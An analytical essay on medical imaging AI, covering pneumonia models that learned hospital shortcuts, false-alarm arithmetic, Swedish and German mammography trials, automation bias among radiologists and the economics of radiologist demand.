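The best-known test of whether such programs work at other hospitals came a year after CheXNet. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained the same type of network on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both together. They tested each version on new images from the hospitals that had supplied its training data and on images from elsewhere, including a group of hospitals in Indiana.

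| Source of training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at the NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The model trained on both sources looks by far the best, with a score of 0.931 on the mixed images, but it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The gap arose because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH ones. In the mixture, most of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most of those without it came from the NIH, so a model could rank them quite well by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues checked this with a rule that ignored the images and gave every Mount Sinai X-ray the higher score. It reached an AUC of 0.861.

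A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, which differs between hospitals. But the network could also identify the hospital from most other regions of the image, perhaps because of differences in processing or compression.

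Training a program only for the hospital that will use it doesn't remove the danger. At Mount Sinai, the network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a program could score better by recognising the machine.

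Zech and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether the pneumonia models used the shortcut, since the evidence so far doesn't prove it. They drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other hospital, the score on new images from the two hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The researchers had changed only where the patients with pneumonia came from, which made the test result look much better even though the software had become worse.

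The drop between hospitals has other explanations too. The Mount Sinai labels counted a case as pneumonia if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, so the models were partly being tested on a different task. In Indiana, the two models trained on a single source did not do significantly worse than on X-rays from that source, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, too few to rule out a real drop.

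Mousa writes that performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Of the models in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. Developers can address the problem by training on images from many hospitals and testing on images from others. The prostate MRI model that Hall describes, for example, did well on data from several countries.

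### Scans that the tests left out

Test sets also tend to leave out the hardest scans. Researchers need to know the right answer to score a program, so they usually keep cases on which two or three experts agree or for which a laboratory has examined the tissue. They also discard images that are blurry, too dark or taken from an odd angle. These choices are reasonable, but together they leave clear images of obvious cases, which are also the easiest for doctors. In a 2022 study that Mousa cites, a pneumonia program did poorly when the disease was mild or when another lung condition resembled it.

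Poor images are also more common among the patients who most need a diagnosis. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Patients who are confused or struggling to breathe also can't easily hold still. Software can also misread objects that its developers didn't think of. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding, because the metal creates bright streaks. A radiologist who knows that the patient has just had an operation won't make this mistake.

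Doctors' scores on test sets can also be a poor guide to their performance in practice. Mousa cites a study of 27 doctors who read mammograms, which found almost no correlation between their accuracy on a standard test set and their accuracy on real patients. This is a reason to be cautious about any comparison of software and radiologists on selected images.

### One program for each question

A chest CT scan might show lung nodules, a broken rib and calcium in the arteries of the heart, and until recently detecting each one required a separate program. According to Mousa, programs for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of radiology programs but apply to only a minority of American scans. A program can match a specialist at the one task it was built for, but the radiologist still has to read the whole scan.

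Running many programs on the same scan also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a hospital runs 20 programs, each with a specificity of 95%, on a healthy person's scan, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

This limitation is weakening quickly. RADAR, the Chinese model for abdominal CT, checks for 146 conditions at once. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes another general model, which drafts a whole report on an X-ray and takes account of earlier images and the patient's clinical details. CheXNet could not do this. According to the paper, though, most comparable models still handle only one kind of image, overwhelmingly the chest X-ray.

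### Why most alarms are false

Some of the disappointment in hospitals arose because few of the patients screened have the disease, so even a program that stays as accurate as it was on tests raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 10,000 women have a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and 60 of them have cancer. A program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 54 of the 60. It also flags 10% of the 9,940 women without cancer, or 994. Only 54 of its 1,048 alarms, about 5%, are correct.

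The same program can look far better in a test than in screening. Cancer is rare among screened women, so researchers often add extra cases to the test instead of collecting a huge number of ordinary mammograms. If 5,000 of the 10,000 women had cancer, the program would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 500 false ones, and 90% of its alarms would be right. Its sensitivity, specificity and AUC would be the same in both settings.

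As Knowable Magazine points out, most diseases are fairly uncommon, so this problem affects most diagnostic software. In the screening example, specificity would have to rise to about 99.5% for half of the alarms to be right. Zech and colleagues set their combined model to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases. On new images from the two hospitals that supplied its training data, 28% of its alarms were right. In Indiana, where the model was less accurate and only 1% of X-rays showed pneumonia, it flagged 77% of the people without the disease, and 1.3% of its alarms were right.

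### The Swedish and German mammography studies

Software nevertheless has its strongest evidence in mammography. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software first estimated each woman's risk (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 2026). Radiologists still read every mammogram with the software's help, one for low- and intermediate-risk examinations and two for high-risk ones.

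The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that in the first published results, which covered the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In a later analysis, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with no significant increase in false positives.

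Finding more cancers doesn't prove that women are better off, because some small cancers would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, and many are ones that radiologists missed. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the final figures.

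| Final MASAI result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial showed, as intended, that AI support was not meaningfully worse than double reading, but whether it was better is less certain. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could explain the difference. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from the extra cancers found at screening, which would include any harmless ones. The European panel argues that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. That seems likely, though only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

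Cutting the reading workload by almost half with no apparent loss of safety would be a large gain even if patients did not benefit. The number of false alarms was also manageable. Screening the 10,000 women in the earlier example at the AI group's sensitivity and specificity would produce 48 correct recalls and about 149 false ones, so roughly a quarter of the women recalled would have cancer. These figures are for radiologists and software working together, and the radiologists dismissed many of the findings the software flagged.

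The German study, PRAIM, was larger and closer to ordinary practice, but it was not randomised, and radiologists chose whether to use the software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. The software marked examinations that looked clearly normal, and it warned radiologists if they had passed a mammogram that it rated highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women when they used it.

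Radiologists in PRAIM chose when to use the software, so the examinations they read with it may have differed from those they read without it. PRAIM adjusted for this statistically, but adjustment is less convincing than random assignment. The study is useful mainly because its detection results agree with those of the Swedish trial, even though it took place in another country and used a different product.

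### Why mammography suits software

Screening mammography avoids most of the problems that affected CheXNet. The software's main task is to detect one disease, and technicians take the same standard views of every woman. Most of the women are well and can hold still. Biopsies and later diagnoses show who had cancer, so developers don't have to rely on the wording of a report. National screening programmes store millions of similar images.

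Double reading also helps, because software can take over part of the second reader's work while a person still reads every scan. A hospital where one radiologist reads each scan has no second reading for software to take over. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) explains that European programmes want this help because they are screening wider age groups, many places are short of breast radiologists, and double reading doubles the work on images that are nearly all normal.

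The editorial also describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations, in which a commercial program reached an AUC of 0.93. If only the examinations that the program rated as high-risk had gone to a radiologist for a second reading, human reading would have fallen by about 70%, but 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found would have been missed. The researchers applied this rule to old scans, so the study shows what might be possible but little about how radiologists would behave under the rule.

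Even in mammography, software that performs well on average may not perform well in a particular place. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis of studies from 2015 to 2025, found an average AUC of about 0.89 for software working alone. But a new study's result would probably fall anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96, and neither the year nor the design of the studies explained the spread. A screening programme that buys the software therefore has to test it on its own patients.

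### General-purpose models on hard cases

Mammography programs, RADAR and the prostate MRI model, all specialised systems, are the clearest cases of software that matches or beats specialists on a defined set of images. General-purpose chatbots learned mostly from text and ordinary pictures, but they have improved very fast at radiology.

The best AI model tested on *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* in August 2025 scored 30%, well below even the trainees. Three months later Google released Gemini 3.0 Pro. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested it on the same 50 cases, which they had kept private, in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. It scored 51% in its ordinary web version and averaged 57% over three runs at a setting that allowed more reasoning. That put it ahead of the trainees but still well behind qualified radiologists.

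In one case of acute appendicitis, GPT-5 had failed to locate the appendix and switched between other bowel diseases before giving the wrong diagnosis. Gemini found the appendix, described the swelling around it and ruled out five conditions that look similar.

Two radiologists chose difficult cases for the test, so a model that fails on many of them might still do well on routine scans. But the test is easier than ordinary work in other ways. Each case was a single image, whereas in practice nobody picks out the relevant image from a CT scan beforehand. Each also had one unambiguous diagnosis, because the radiologists left out cases that needed laboratory results or had several plausible answers.

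On the second version of the test, in 2026, the best model nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy, and most of the remaining gap came from overconfidence. The Decoder reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at recognising when to hand a case to a human, though it led on neither accuracy nor the overall score. Overconfidence may be easier to fix than misreading images, since a developer can train a model to abstain, but it matters a great deal in a hospital, where a doctor has to decide which answers to check.

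*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that models can answer some questions about an X-ray without relying on the picture, so a correct answer may not show that a model read the scan. This resembles the hospital shortcut of 2018, except that the clue may now lie in the wording of the question or in what is usually true of such patients.

The other test, *ABRA* (2026), had ten models operate the software that radiologists use to view scans. When the test supplied the findings, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 out of 1 for marking them on the images, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00. When the models had to find the abnormalities themselves, their scores fell to 0.03 and 0.02, and the best of the ten scored 0.25. The models did better at rating how suspicious a breast scan looked, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64.

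The difference between the tasks helps explain why these scores are lower than the near-specialist accuracy on the Last Exam. A model can draw on its extensive knowledge of medicine to name the disease in a well-chosen picture. To mark a small abnormality, it has to search the scan and find the exact location, as radiologists do all day.

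## What happens when radiologists work with the software

With most radiology software, a radiologist still reads the scan and signs the report, so the software's value to patients depends on how the radiologist uses its output. Software that outperforms most radiologists on a test can fail to improve their diagnoses, and in some experiments doctors who used software missed cancers that others found without it.

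### One scan, from order to signature

Suppose a patient arrives in an emergency department short of breath. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, and orders a CT scan. Technicians inject a dye that makes the blood vessels look white, then take hundreds of cross-sectional images. The scan then joins the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. The radiologist opens it, searches the white vessels for dark gaps, dictates a report, checks the text and signs it. In a teaching hospital, a trainee may interpret the scan first.

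Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied what software adds to this sequence at a large academic health system. Between 2019 and 2022, eight of its sites adopted a program that checks each scan for clots as it enters the worklist. If the program detects one, it moves the scan to the top and shows an orange alert, with the key image and a heat map over the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey mark. The researchers had records of 117,063 scans from before and after the change.

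The alerts could rarely save time by moving urgent scans up the queue, because for the typical radiologist 99.7% of them arrived when the scan was already open. The average time from order to diagnosis was 3.57 hours before the program was introduced and 3.72 hours afterward. Reading was a small part of that wait, since radiologists typically took about 15 minutes from starting a report to signing it.

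The program also gave radiologists more to check. They rejected about 16% of its alarms, which meant looking at each marked spot and deciding it was not a clot. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says that detection and triage programs can slow radiologists down because somebody has to sort the true findings from the false ones.

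In the study, the average radiologist read 5.3 of these scans a month before the program and 10.4 after it, with no clear change in patients' death rates. But the health system was also scanning more people and its staff had changed, and the authors acknowledge that either could explain the increase.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a scan for a human reader, is much older than deep learning. The US Food and Drug Administration approved a CAD program for mammograms in 1998 after promising results on test sets. By 2010, according to Mousa, radiologists used CAD on about 74% of American mammograms, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, paid them extra for it.

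Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram first, then look at the software's marks and reconsider, but the software made too many marks. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites a sensitivity of about 90% for one leading program, ImageChecker, which placed an average of 2.06 marks per case. About five in every 1,000 screened women have cancer, so a radiologist would see roughly 400 marks for every one woman with the disease.

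In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, the software put at least one mark on 64% of the cases, and readers were more likely to recall women whose mammograms had marks, even when the women were healthy. The marks may not have caused all of these recalls, since doctors often find the same shadows suspicious without them.

The best-known study of CAD in ordinary clinics covered more than 429,000 mammograms from 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington between 1998 and 2002. After seven of the facilities introduced CAD, their radiologists recalled 13.2% of women for more tests, up from 10.1%, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. The number of cancers they found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

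Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0% with CAD, but chance could explain the difference. Only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer, too few to rule out a modest benefit. A 2008 study led by Gromet was more favourable. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that a single reader found a larger share of cancers with CAD, while recalls rose only slightly. Gromet argued that most American practices could not afford a second reader and that CAD offered patients a comparable benefit.

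In contrast, a review that Mousa describes found that CAD did not raise the detection rate and led to about 10% more recalls, whereas a second human reader found more cancers and slightly reduced recalls. CAD may have helped some radiologists a little, but that benefit is small and uncertain for software used on three quarters of the country's mammograms. Like Watson for Oncology later, CAD spread before anyone knew whether it helped, but it became much more widely used.

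### Automation bias

CAD may have helped so little partly because it changed how radiologists looked at mammograms without marks. Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation.

Alberdi and colleagues set out to measure how often mammogram readers go wrong when computer-aided detection (CAD) does, and found signs that CAD's errors can lead readers to miss cancers they would otherwise have found. An earlier British trial with 50 readers had found that CAD made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. For the new study, the researchers assembled 60 cases, including 30 with cancer, 20 of which CAD had missed. Twenty readers from the earlier trial saw the cases with CAD's marks and found 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were just hard, the researchers showed the same films without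 marks to 19 other readers, who found 68%.

| What CAD had done | Number of cancers | Found by readers with marks | Found by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Placed no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The authors suggest that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance. CAD marked so many healthy women's films that an unmarked film stood out. A reader might then stop searching too early, or might notice something odd and decide it was harmless. Few readers seem to have realised how badly the software was performing. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire, and five of those ten thought the marks were more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting.

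The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers without marks also did better on the cancers that CAD had marked correctly, and they recalled slightly more healthy women. Neither difference was statistically significant, but this group may have been more inclined to recall women. CAD also missed far more cancers in this set than it normally would. But the gap between the groups was widest where CAD had placed no marks, as the explanation predicts.

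Eye-tracking supports the idea that readers search less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when AI wrongly cleared mammograms with cancer. Readers also spent less time looking at those cases.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), measured how much experience protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms scored correctly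 from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Experience helped more in a small 2025 experiment on aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 cases with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scans normal 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time with or without the AI.

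These results come from cases where the software was wrong, and anyone who takes advice into account will do worse when the advice is bad. To find out whether doctors trust the software too much, researchers also have to measure how much the software helps doctors when it is right.

### An accurate model that did not help

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past chest X-ray cases from Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, which several of CheXNet's developers helped build. It estimates the probability of each condition from the image alone.

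The radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray only, with the X-ray and the AI's estimates, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, or with all three. Most saw each case once, but 33 read the same cases under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier reading. They gave a probability for each disease and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

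By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet its help did not make them more accurate on average, and their readings took 4% longer. The gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they had not ignored it. The clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. An ideal combination of the AI's estimates and the radiologists' own would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

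The average combined gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI than without it when it estimated a very low probability of disease, and worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range.

The authors explain this with a model of how people change their minds. It uses odds, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. An ideal reasoner multiplies the odds from their own reading by the strength of whatever new evidence the AI provides. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model then gives each part a weight:

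log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

Both weights are 1 for an ideal reasoner. For the radiologists, the best estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so they gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own view. The paper's term for this is automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, and the AI provides new evidence that should multiply the odds by four. The right answer is 50%, but a radiologist with these weights would say about 30%.

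The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as an independent opinion, although it was based on the same image they had seen. If the AI's estimate reflects a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, the radiologist's estimate should stay at 20%, but it rises to 30%. Counting the same evidence twice in this way can make a diagnosis worse, whereas giving good advice too little weight only loses some of its benefit.

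This is compatible with the mammography experiments, because a doctor can give a program too little weight overall and still sometimes follow it when it is wrong. The form of the advice may also matter, since CheXpert gave percentages, CAD gave marks, and Dratsch's simulated product gave a single score.

Radiologists may also learn from using the software for months, an effect a short experiment can't show. In the lung-clot study, they rejected 30% of the program's alarms in the first year and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say this could reflect learning or growing automation bias. As in Watson's concordance studies, their data mostly record whether the radiologist and the program agreed, not which was right.

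### Assist every reading, or divide the cases?

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's advice with their own judgment, it may be better to withhold the advice and divide the cases between them and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues worked out how to do this for one common finding, a cloudy area in the lungs. The AI would look at every X-ray first. Depending on its estimate, the case would then go to the AI alone, to a radiologist who could see the estimate, or to a radiologist who could not.

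The researchers priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and the AI's at nothing, and varied the cost of missing a disease. When a miss cost less than $100, the best policy left almost every case to the AI. When a miss was very expensive, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. This division of cases was more accurate than having radiologists read everything and saved about half of their time.

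The saving would be smaller in a real department, because the calculation covers one finding at a time. A radiologist who leaves the question of cloudy lungs to the AI still has to open the X-ray to look for a broken rib. The result also depends on these radiologists' errors in combining the evidence. Without those errors, the best policy would have them work with the AI far more often.

Software could help radiologists because the two make different mistakes. In Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* (2026), Langlotz imagines an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists who find 90%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would miss 0.5%. But that figure holds only if the radiologist searches as carefully as before and accepts every correct finding, which the experiments make doubtful. Five radiology societies acknowledged the problem in a 2024 statement,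 *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

Dratsch told RSNA that showing radiologists the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. That can't be enough by itself, because the radiologists in Agarwal's study saw probabilities and still did no better on average with the software.

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a newer mammography program that sorts its predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases. It advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement for the uncertain ones. Radiologists reached a sensitivity of 95% with this program, compared with 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% unaided.

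This fits Agarwal's finding that the harm comes from uncertain predictions, but the evidence is preliminary. Overall AUC did not differ significantly from that of unaided reading, so the readers may have become more inclined to suspect cancer without getting better at recognising it. About a third of the women whom unaided readers cleared had cancer, so the test was also very different from ordinary screening.

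Screening programmes can use software both to assist radiologists and to divide up the work. In the Swedish mammography trial, the software's risk estimate determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. When radiologists work with AI on every scan, Nina Kottler, an executive at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, recommends tracking how often each of them agrees with it. She told Smithsonian magazine that someone should talk to a radiologist who accepts 99 out of 100 results from a program known to be 95% accurate. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, more than a quarter of physicians said they had received no training in AI, and only 11% said they had received a lot.

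### Drafted reports and adoption

Software that drafts the report seems to save more time than software that marks the image. Hall (2026), in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, describes Kottler's results from eight million reports, in which efficiency rose by 20% for CT scans and about 31% for X-rays when radiologists started from an AI draft. Rad AI, which sells a tool that writes the concluding section of a report, says its tool saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift, according to Imaging Technology News.

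These figures come from people in the business, but they are plausible, because correcting a text is usually quicker than dictating one. If efficiency means reports per hour, a gain of 31% reduces the time for each X-ray by about a quarter. Hospital radiologists who spend about a third of their day interpreting scans would save 8% or 9% of the day, even if every scan were an X-ray. A radiologist who works from home and does little besides interpret scans would save much more. Drafts may also bring back the problem Alberdi and colleagues found with CAD, since a radiologist may be reassured when the draft doesn't mention a finding.

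Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun to pilot or deploy AI reported a high degree of success. Both figures are old for a field that changes this quickly. The first also counts a radiologist who occasionally sees an AI alert the same as one who starts every report from an AI draft, so it is a poor guide to how much of the work AI has changed.

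## Why demand for radiologists kept rising

Software has saved radiologists little time so far, and the number of scans has grown faster than the number of people who read them. Even much better software might not leave radiologists short of work, depending on how much of their job is reading scans and whether doctors order more scans when reading becomes quick and cheap.

### Headcount, vacancies and pay

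The United States had 38,306 practising radiologists in 2022, 12% more than in 2010, according to a Yale study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Most of the increase matched population growth, as the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

Hospitals kept training radiologists despite Hinton's advice to stop. They offered a record 1,478 radiology training posts in 2026, according to Radiology Business' *News Alert* (2026); the Yale researchers counted 1,090 in 2010. But the APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors, reports that the pool of applicants for diagnostic radiology has shrunk by 15.5% since 2023. In 2026, 25 of the 1,239 entry-level posts in diagnostic radiology went unfilled, compared with one in 2022, according to AuntMinnie (2026). A Texas radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez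 that talk of AI replacing the profession may discourage medical students, though the fall in applicants could have other causes.

An analysis by the recruiting site RadBoard, cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez, found 7,469 advertisements for radiology jobs in May 2026, of which 1,470 were more than 60 days old. That is about one advertisement for every five radiologists in the country, although a hospital and a recruiter may both advertise the same job. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% from the year before, according to a survey by the medical news site Medscape.

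These numbers may overstate the shortage. Radiology Business' *Best of the Week* (2026) describes a report that found the shortage real but smaller and more local than people believed. According to the American College of Radiology, federal forecasters expect the supply of radiologists to meet 90% of demand in 2038, compared with 88% for physicians overall.

Some of the shortage comes from departures. The American College of Radiology says the share of radiologists who leave the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. In a workforce of about 38,000, that rise means roughly 500 more departures a year, or about a third of the number of training posts. However, AuntMinnie's *Attrition isn't to blame for radiologist shortage in U.S* describes a study that found radiologists leave at a lower rate than other health care providers and concluded that departures are not a main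 cause of the shortage. Both findings can be true, because the rate for radiologists could double and still be lower than the rate for other providers.

Britain's reported shortage of radiologists looks worse. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* covers every radiology department in the National Health Service (NHS). At the end of 2025, the NHS had the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultant radiologists, its fully qualified specialists, 4.3% more than a year earlier. In England, the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, rose by 9% in the latest financial year. The college estimates that Britain needs another 2,313 radiologists, a shortfall of 32%.

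The college campaigns for more posts, and its shortfall is an estimate of the extra staff needed for safe care, not a count of vacancies. In 2025, 38% of departments had a hiring freeze, while the NHS spent £362 million on outside companies, overtime and temporary staff to get scans read. There were 11 applicants for each training place. Britain has plenty of scans to read and doctors who want to read them, but the NHS has not paid for enough permanent posts.

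### More scans per patient

Older people need more scans, but ageing explains only part of the growth. Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* reports projections by the Neiman Health Policy Institute, which is linked to the American College of Radiology. The institute's researchers expect population growth and ageing to raise American use of imaging by 17% to 27% over the 30 years to 2055, depending on the type of scan. That is less than 1% a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a 25% rise in radiologists' caseloads between 2018 and early 2025, or more than 3% a year. The comparison is rough, but most of the recent growth must have come from something other than population growth and ageing.

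The Royal College of Radiologists reports that English emergency departments ordered twice as many CT scans in 2023/24 as in 2016/17, while visits per 100,000 people stayed about the same. Patients can't have aged enough in seven years to explain the increase. The college points to guidelines that recommend more scans, new screening programmes and doctors who are less willing to take risks. It also suspects that some doctors order a scan when they should examine the patient or ask a senior colleague.

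American doctors also order more imaging per patient. A study described in the ACR Bulletin found that imaging per Medicare patient rose 13%, measured in the units Medicare uses to price doctors' work. Most of these patients were already over 65, so an aging population can't be the main reason.

Software that reads scans has done little to offset this growth. In the British census, 58% of departments used AI to help interpret images. Of those, 13% said it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and the rest saw no change. AI that drafts reports did better, with 24% of its users saying it had reduced their workload, but only 11% of departments had it. The answers cover one year and include tools that hospitals had only just installed, so the benefits may still grow.

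AI that speeds up the scanner may have added to radiologists' work. More departments said it had increased their workload than reduced it, and the college suggests that faster scanners produce more scans to report.

### How much labour faster reading would save

A short calculation shows how far software could reduce the need for radiologists. Let *s* be the share of a radiologist's time spent reading scans, and suppose software makes reading *k* times faster. If each scan used to take one unit of work, it now takes

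work per scan = (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

Mousa cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If software doubles their reading speed, that part of the work halves, and total work per scan falls by 18%. Hospitals then need as many radiologists as before if the number of scans grows by 22% (1/0.82 ≈ 1.22). American caseloads grew by more than that in about seven years.

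The result is very different for a radiologist who works from home and does almost nothing but read scans. If reading takes 90% of the time, doubling its speed cuts the work per scan from 1 unit to 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55 units. The number of scans then has to rise by 82% to keep the same number of radiologists busy.

| Share of time spent reading | Work per scan if reading is twice as fast | Rise in scans that keeps labour constant | Rise needed if reading takes no time at all |
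|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (American hospital staff, 2012) | 82% | 22% | 56% |
| 48% (British consultants, 2025) | 76% | 32% | 92% |
| 90% (illustration of a remote reader) | 55% | 82% | 900% |

The British figure is an estimated average from the Royal College of Radiologists, which says that workloads vary a great deal. An average can also hide differences between groups of radiologists. A commenter on Mousa's essay objected that the 2012 study covered only hospital staff, while many radiologists now work remotely and hardly ever deal with patients.

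This is a good objection, and it will matter more if remote work keeps growing. In early 2026, 49.3% of the openings at radiology groups owned by private equity firms were fully remote, compared with 12.8% at hospital systems, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*. In Britain, about a tenth of consultant radiologists now work mainly for companies that read scans remotely, and the number who do has more than doubled in five years.

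The calculation also assumes that all the other work grows in step with the number of scans, which is partly true. A radiologist who reads 22% more scans will probably take more calls from other doctors, but won't have 22% more trainees to teach. If the other work did not grow at all, the number of scans would have to double to keep everyone busy, whatever the value of *s*, because only more reading could fill the time saved on reading. The 22% threshold for hospital staff is therefore too low. The assumption hardly matters for remote readers, because their threshold is already 82%.

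Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, argued to Quiroz-Gutierrez that when a machine takes over one of doctors' tasks, they spend more time on the others. This has some support in Britain, where consultants' weekly time in meetings about patients' treatment rose from about 4 hours in 2015 to 6.4 in 2025. Software contributed little to that rise, though, and a hospital short of money might prefer to employ fewer people.

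Faster reading could also change the long-range forecasts. The Neiman researchers expect the supply of radiologists to grow by nearly 26% by 2055, about as fast as the use of imaging, so the shortage would persist. But if software doubled reading speed and reading took 36% of the job, each scan would take 18% less work, and 27% more scans would need only about 4% more work (1.27 × 0.82 = 1.04). The shortage could then become a surplus unless doctors ordered many more scans per patient.

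### The lesson of digital imaging

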